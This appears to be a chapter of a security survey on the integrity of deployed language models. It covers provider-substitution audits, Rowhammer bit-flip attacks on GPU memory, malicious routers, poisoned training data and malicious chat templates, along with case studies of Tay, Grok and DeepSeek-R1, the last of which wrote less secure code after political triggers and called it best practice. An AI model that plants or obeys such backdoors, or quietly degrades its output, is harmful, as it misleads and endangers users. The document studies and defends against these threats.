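The auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores of all the answers add up as closely as possible to zero, which cancels most of the effect of the service's settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, Mei's team generated answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings and chose a count that the genuine model's answers would exceed at most 5% of the time under any of these combinations.

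In audits of 200 answers, the thresholds ranged from 5 to 8. If a service substitutes another model for 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 answers will come from the substitute. With a threshold of 7, the auditor flags the service if at least 8 answers stand out. Flagging is likely if the substitute writes very differently from the claimed model, but much less likely if the two models are closely related.

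The table shows how often the audit detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens, and longer ones had up to 400 and were generated with the service's normal settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
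| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller sibling, Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Smaller sibling, Gemma-4-26B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 cases tested. On short answers, two earlier methods detected nothing when Mei's team calibrated them the same way. The previous release of Qwen was the hardest substitute to detect. With longer answers, the detection rate for that release was 69% when another company served it and zero when Qwen's developer did, so the result depends on how a service runs the substitute as well as on which model it is.

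The researchers also audited 26 endpoints that they considered honest. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, below their limit of 10%, and most rates were under 1%. They judged honesty from the providers' documentation and a short test, so they couldn't rule out cheating at some of the 26.

Mei and colleagues analysed ten endpoints with more unusual settings separately. One provider openly adds its own instructions to every conversation, and the audit flagged it 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on longer ones. The audit also flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time when the calibration omitted repetition penalties and similar settings. Innocent explanations should therefore be considered before a flagged provider is accused of dishonesty.

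An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. But an auditor can't use this method on models whose weights are secret, including the OpenAI and Gemini models sold by shadow APIs.

### Flipping one bit in a model's memory

An attacker who corrupts a model while it is running may cause a customer to receive a wrong answer, even when the service is honest and nobody alters the answer itself. One way to do this is Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in rows of cells. Reading one row repeatedly can drain charge from neighboring rows, and a bit there may flip before the chip refreshes its charge.

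In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this to the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They used an NVIDIA A6000, a popular workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out.

The damage depends on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format for weights has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent E and ten for the fraction m:

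weight = (−1)^sign × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

The first bit of the exponent is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. The layer multiplies its input by this number, and the result can be far larger than everything the other weights contribute. Flipping a bit in the fraction usually matters much less, because it changes the weight by at most half.

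Lin and colleagues confirmed this by attacking five well-known image classifiers that were right 71% of the time on average. Flipping one exponent bit reduced the average to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among the 1,000 possible answers. Flips in the fraction had almost no effect. The attacker didn't need to know which weight was most important, since trying eight positions was usually enough to ruin a model.

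The attacker in GPUHammer can't choose the classifier's answers, so this is closer to an attack on availability than to the targeted backdoors that Gu and Yao planted. Earlier research had used bit flips to plant backdoors, but GPUHammer didn't attempt this.

GPUHammer also works only under certain conditions:

- The attacker can run programs on the same GPU as the victim, as some cloud services allow when customers take turns using one.
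- The victim's weights are in the same section of memory as the rows the attacker reads. Lin's team achieved this by freeing a vulnerable piece of memory just before the victim's program asked for some.
- Error correction is off, which was the default.

The researchers could flip only eight bits in the four sections of memory they tested, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. NVIDIA's feature for dividing a GPU between customers also prevents this attack by giving each customer separate sections of memory.

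### How error correction fails

Error correction adds check data to each small block of memory. If one bit flips, the check data shows which one, and the GPU changes it back. If two flip, the GPU detects the error but can't repair it. Three flipped bits can look the same as an error in a different single bit. The GPU then flips that correct bit, leaving four bits wrong, and continues without detecting the remaining errors.

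Turning on error correction stopped GPUHammer, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence. Error correction slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. Three more attacks, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, appeared in the following year. They gave the attacker control of the whole computer by flipping bits in the tables that record which parts of memory each program may use. But like GPUHammer, they caused so few flips that error correction could stop them.

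Memory chips have a built-in defence that watches for rows a program reads unusually often, so attackers also read decoy rows to divert it. Earlier GPU attacks read the decoys about as often as the rows beside their target. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), presented in November, overcame this defence by working out when the chip checks for attacks and spending more of the remaining time on the rows beside its target.

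| Attack | Bits flipped per gigabyte on an A6000, error correction off |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same block. When the researchers turned on error correction and attacked four sections of an A6000's memory, they caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't repair, and one that it didn't detect. Each detected error crashes the GPU, and an attacker could cause one about once an hour.

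Even when the GPU detects the error, programs can go on using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the crash, and Lin's team used that time to take control of the computer. This worked only if a separate protection, which limits the main memory a GPU can reach, was off, while the undetected error gave them control even with that protection on. Finding suitable bits took four days, after which the attack took less than two minutes.

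Lin and colleagues didn't use GPUThor to change a model's weights, but someone who controls the computer can replace the model, its chat template or its answers, and can choose the false result rather than just ruin accuracy. In the tests with error correction on, the attacker was the GPU's only user, so the tests showed a danger to the computer's owner but not directly to another customer sharing the GPU.

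GPUThor worked on all four GPUs of one older NVIDIA family. The researchers saw no flips on newer models with the same type of memory, or on GPUs with the high-bandwidth memory common in data centres. They expect others may be able to adapt the method. An administrator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

### What each remedy proves

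The simplest protection against a dishonest router is to connect to the provider directly. This gives up the convenience of a router and isn't possible everywhere, so researchers have proposed ways to check the answers or the service.

**Signed responses.** Liu's team suggests that providers sign every answer, much as email services sign messages to show which domain they came from. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool call and a random number that the customer sends with the request. The random number would prevent a router from reusing an old answer. If a router changed the package name "requests" to "reqeusts" in a tool call, the signature would become invalid. The researchers knew of no major provider that signed tool calls. A signature wouldn't stop a router from copying passwords, and a provider that secretly used a cheaper model could still sign its answers.

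An agent needs to check the signature before it acts. Models send answers in pieces, and Xie and colleagues warn that an agent may run an early tool call before a signature at the end arrives.

**Attested hardware.** Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that even the computer's owner can't read or change. The processor calculates and signs a fingerprint of the program, a process called attestation. In June 2026, Xie's team built a router called AEGIS that handles readable text only inside an enclave. The customer's software checks the fingerprint first and sends nothing if it is wrong.

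AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack in Liu's study. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request, which the model took about a second to answer, and 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte request. The fingerprint proves which program is running, but somebody still has to read the code to check that it isn't malicious. The researchers kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make this practical. The router's owner can still see the size and timing of messages, which may be enough to reconstruct some of the text.

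AEGIS also assumes that the provider is honest. Attested model serving goes further by putting the software that runs the model inside protected hardware, so customers can check that software before sending a request, but they can use only the models that the service hosts. The attestation would have to cover the weights as well as the software to rule out substitution, and it might not reveal a bit that flipped after the model had loaded.

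Statistical audits need no help from the provider and can detect a cheaper model even if every answer carries a valid signature. But they test batches of answers rather than individual ones, so a router that changes one command in a thousand would almost certainly pass an audit like Mei's.

**Tamper-evident logs** let people add entries but make later changes obvious. Liu's version uses about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. It doesn't block anything, but after an attack it helps investigators find out which sessions went through a bad router.

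| Remedy | What it can prove | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed responses | The answer hasn't changed since the provider signed it | Substitution by the provider; corrupted memory | Providers must add signatures |
| Attested router | Approved code passed the answer on unchanged | A dishonest provider | About 6 ms per small request; code review |
| Attested model serving | Approved software ran the model | Faults after loading; weights outside the attestation | Fewer models to choose from |
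| Statistical audit | Nothing for certain, but can give strong evidence of substitution | Rare changes; very similar models | Under $0.16 and a few minutes of computing |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed the record since | Changes made before the entry | Storage; no immediate protection |

A log's contents depend on where it is kept. If the developer in the earlier example keeps one, it will contain the command to install "reqeusts", because that is what arrived. The provider's log will contain "requests". Neither log looks suspicious on its own, so an investigator has to compare them. A customer who bought access through a chain of resellers may not know which provider to ask.

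## How integrity failures have appeared in deployed generative models

Investigations of public chatbots often start with a screenshot, long before anyone can compare logs. It may show a false claim, a program with a security hole, an extremist remark, or an answer to a request that the model should have refused. Any of these can result from an attack at almost any point in the system, or occur without an attack. A chatbot that gives a false casualty figure for a battle may have learned it from poisoned training data, found it on a web page while answering, been instructed to give it, or made it up. A malicious router could also have changed the figure after the model answered.

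Investigators can narrow down the cause by checking the version history for what the company changed shortly before the trouble began, such as the weights, the software or the system prompt (standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation). They can also check logs for the exact text that the model received and returned. If a clean copy of the model gives a normal answer to the same input, the fault probably lies in the suspect copy's weights or packaged files. If a word reliably turns the behaviour on and off, investigators know what triggers it, but not whether anyone planted it. The company that runs a chatbot holds most of this evidence and decides how much to publish.

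### Tay and its users

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter and learned from those conversations. Some users deliberately provoked it, and it began posting inflammatory and offensive tweets. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes the users' actions as data poisoning.

Many people believed that users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay typed "repeat after me" before an offensive phrase, and that Tay both repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. That may be right, but Microsoft didn't give enough detail at the time to confirm it. According to the technology magazine PCWorld, Microsoft's Peter Lee took responsibility for not foreseeing the attack but didn't explain how it worked.

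A chatbot can repeat a phrase on command without learning anything. If that was all Tay did, the words were the users' own and Microsoft could have fixed the problem by removing one feature. If Tay went on to use the phrases with people who hadn't asked for them, the users had poisoned its training. An investigator could tell which happened by checking the logs for offensive tweets in conversations where nobody had prompted one. Because the users interfered on purpose, Tay suffered an integrity violation even if no poisoning took place.

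### Grok's change of instructions in May 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who mention it on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics.

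xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt. In the company's statement, quoted by the news site Gizmodo, somebody made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that whoever did it had got around xAI's review process for prompt changes. The company reversed the change and promised controls to stop employees from altering the prompt without review.

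The symptoms fit this explanation well. Grok receives its system prompt with every question, so a political instruction can affect an answer about baseball. Poisoned training data would more likely affect answers on related subjects. It also wouldn't explain why the trouble started and stopped abruptly, unless xAI had replaced the model at those times.

The account comes from xAI, which did not publicly identify the person responsible. An employee might have meant to manipulate users, or might have tested an instruction without permission and misjudged its effect. The edit history and the employee's messages could help show which. Outsiders can inspect the system prompts that xAI later published on GitHub, but these don't prove what Grok's prompt contained on 14 May.

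The Decoder (2025), a news site about AI, reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. Grok had separately questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and xAI did not make clear whether the May change had caused that too. A confirmed cause for one bad answer may not explain the others.

### Grok's faulty update in July 2025

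Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed its own update, which went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and ran for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update accidentally brought back old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted people's posts. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, these instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones.

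Musk offered two other explanations. On 9 July, he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which left it open to manipulation. Three days later, in a post quoted by the AI news site Maginative, he described spending hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt and blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (a foundation model is also called a base model). In its apology, however, xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying model.

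All three explanations could be partly true. Grok may have been following old instructions to match its users, some users may have baited it, and it may have learned from plenty of extremist text in training. xAI could measure each contribution by replaying the same conversations with and without the old instructions, and then with a different base model. The result matters because a better system prompt would not remove bad material the model had learned.

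xAI's chatbot posted extremist political claims on X in May and again in July. According to xAI, the May posts appeared because someone had deliberately bypassed the company's controls. The July posts resulted from the company's own mistake, which is not an integrity violation. However, users who exploited that mistake to draw out extremist posts did interfere deliberately, much as Tay's users had.

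### Political terms and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open 671-billion-weight language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The US security company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details about a customer changed the security of R1's code in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

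The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 variations of the system prompt. In one variation, for example, they told R1 that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and used another language model to score the code for security flaws. The scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored.

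| Details in the system prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 19% of the code was vulnerable |
| An industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% of the code was vulnerable |
| The Falun Gong as the customer | R1 refused 45% of requests |

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek's R1 refused some requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. Western models almost always wrote the code. CrowdStrike ran R1's published weights directly, so neither a filter in DeepSeek's app nor a router could have caused the refusals. In some cases R1 planned the program in detail during its reasoning and then declined to write it.

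CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%, but that is relative to the normal rate, and the absolute rise was 8.2 percentage points. Each variation produced 250 answers, so about 68 were vulnerable instead of the expected 48. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking out its most extreme result, because the company gave no comparable figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other prompts about Tibet. The largest of 121 differences will usually overstate the real effect. However, CrowdStrike also found statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong more generally.

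This looks a lot like a backdoor. Ordinary words unrelated to the task make R1's code less secure, the cause is in the weights, and its output includes no warning to the user. In one case, R1 wrote insecure payment code and described it as following PayPal's best practices. But the effect is weak for a planted backdoor. Many triggers in laboratory attacks work more than 90% of the time, whereas R1 still wrote secure code for most of the Tibet prompts.

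CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have led R1 to associate certain groups with bad behaviour in general. CrowdStrike suggests this could be emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad side effects. To show that somebody planted the behaviour, an investigator would need evidence such as training examples that pair these terms with flawed code. Versions of R1 saved during training could also reveal which stage introduced the problem.

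The bias may also spread to derived models. CrowdStrike tested a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model on R1's answers, and found similar biases that were often more extreme. A company could inherit the problem without using R1's own weights. Both an intentional backdoor and an accidental association could spread this way.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

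The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that pose as ordinary news outlets. In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) report that it has nearly 300 active sites, which published 6.3 million articles repeating 115 false claims in 2025. All three work for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard believes the network mainly aims to influence chatbots, not to persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Some researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

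In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating them from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

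Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters and for not publishing the full set. They also say that NewsGuard counted some answers in which the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation. But their own study was small, and three of its 13 questions were about claims the press had already widely debunked, which probably lowered the average.

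An alternative explanation for the bad answers is a lack of reliable information, which researchers call a data void. Nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came in reply to very specific questions that reliable outlets hadn't covered. When a chatbot searches the web for such a topic, it may find little except propaganda.

Later audits found that the problem persisted. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covered general news. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) compared languages, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines.

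| Audit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 chatbots, 10 false claims in the news | Repeated more than 28% of the time |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude, 10 pro-Kremlin claims | Repeated in 15% of answers to typical users' prompts |
| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | 11 chatbots, 10 pro-China claims | Repeated 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 15 claims from Russia, China and Iran | Correctly debunked about three-quarters of the time |

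These audits used different claims and scoring, so they don't show a trend. The Claude figure is three answers out of 20. NPR counted partly correct answers as failures to debunk. It also found that ordinary search results failed to challenge false claims more often than the chatbots did. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

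The audits also can't show whether the falsehoods came from training or from a web search, though some evidence points to search. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and switched to the network's posts on the Russian social network VK. A chatbot that searches the web can change its sources that quickly without retraining. Claude also cited Russian state-affiliated media every time it repeated a pro-Kremlin claim in response to a typical user's prompt. Marc Faddoul of the research group AI Forensics told NewsGuard that press coverage of the network may push the network's sites up in search results, because search engines tend to favour pages that others link to.

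Propaganda can also influence a model through its training data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found text from China's state-coordinated media in public training datasets and ran pretraining experiments to test its influence. They also found that chatbots were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom, though this is only a correlation. Much of the state media text was written for people, and the study does not show that the Pravda network has influenced a model through its training data.

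Getting text into training data takes volume. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the chance that a comment posted under a web page would reach a training dataset. The page must accept comments, the text must survive extraction, and it must then pass the developer's filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages. Automated posting could easily do this, although the estimate covers only comments on other people's sites, not whole sites built by a propagandist. Some developers already take precautions. For example, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed the Pravda network's sites from its training data.

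The dispute over poisoning and poor search results is partly about definitions. Finding a false article through search doesn't poison a chatbot's weights, but a network that deliberately fills a data void so that chatbots will find its articles is still manipulating their answers. An investigator can distinguish search from training as the source of a false claim by asking the same model the same question with web search switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from search. If it remains, the next step is to look for it in the training data.

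A correct answer to a direct question doesn't prove that false information no longer affects a model. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) taught models false information about capital cities and then corrected it. The models gave the right answers again when asked directly, but did little better than chance in a game that depended on the same facts. In a second test, about Australian bushfires, models dropped an inflated figure but kept a misleading story about arson arrests.

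### Malicious models found in 2026

On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face with more than 200,000 downloads. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), a script packaged with the model installed software that stole information from Windows computers. The attackers used the model's name to attract downloads, and the harm came from ordinary malware.

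A case in November 2026 came closer to the attacks researchers had predicted. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models from two accounts. Both accounts had altered the chat templates. Splunk had found no malicious templates there in January, but attackers now appear to be using the method in earnest.

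One account hid a remote-control program for Windows at the end of two model files, after the weights. The account's altered template made the model begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it. The other account published three copies of a model with a template triggered by the words "What is". If the model was running as an agent, the template added an instruction to download and run a script from the internet.

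The version history points to a deliberate attack, though a user might have taken the strange command for a fault in a badly compressed model. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the first account uploaded its models with clean templates on 22 November and replaced them four days later. Düzgün's scanner can also rebuild a clean file with identical weights. If the rebuilt model stops giving the command, the weights were not the cause.

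The five models were downloaded 2,428 times, but downloading one did not by itself make someone a victim. People who downloaded the first account's models before 26 November received the hidden program without the template that activated it, and later users still had to run the command themselves. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November. A copy of one was still available from Ollama, another source of models, and its fingerprint matched the malicious file's.

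None of these incidents involved a confirmed poisoned base model in a commercial service. Microsoft researchers are preparing for that possibility, and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and models could make coding agents run malicious code. Such poisoning could already have happened unnoticed if nobody has used the trigger yet.

### From symptom to cause

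The quickest first step is usually to save the full conversation and rerun it. If the problem recurs, the investigator can change one thing at a time: the wording, the system prompt, web search, the template, the route to the provider and finally the model.

| Symptom | Possible causes | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact with a source | Propaganda or an honest error on a retrieved page; a misread source | The cited page; search logs; the same question with web search off |
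| A false fact without a source | Ordinary error; poisoned training data; edited weights; a hidden instruction | A clean copy's answer; the full text the model received; a search of the training data |
| Insecure code | Weak programming ability; a side effect of other training; a planted backdoor; a malicious router | Repeated tests with and without the suspected trigger; the provider's log; training data |
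| Extremist or off-topic text | A faulty update; an unauthorised prompt change; provocation by users; bad training data | Version history and edit records; the same conversation under the old prompt |
| Missing refusals | Harmless fine-tuning; deliberate removal of safeguards; a jailbreak; a different model | Safety tests before and after fine-tuning; conversation logs; checks on the model's identity |
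| An unexpected link or command | An altered template; a malicious router; instructions on a web page; a backdoor | The original template with the same weights; the provider's log compared with the user's |
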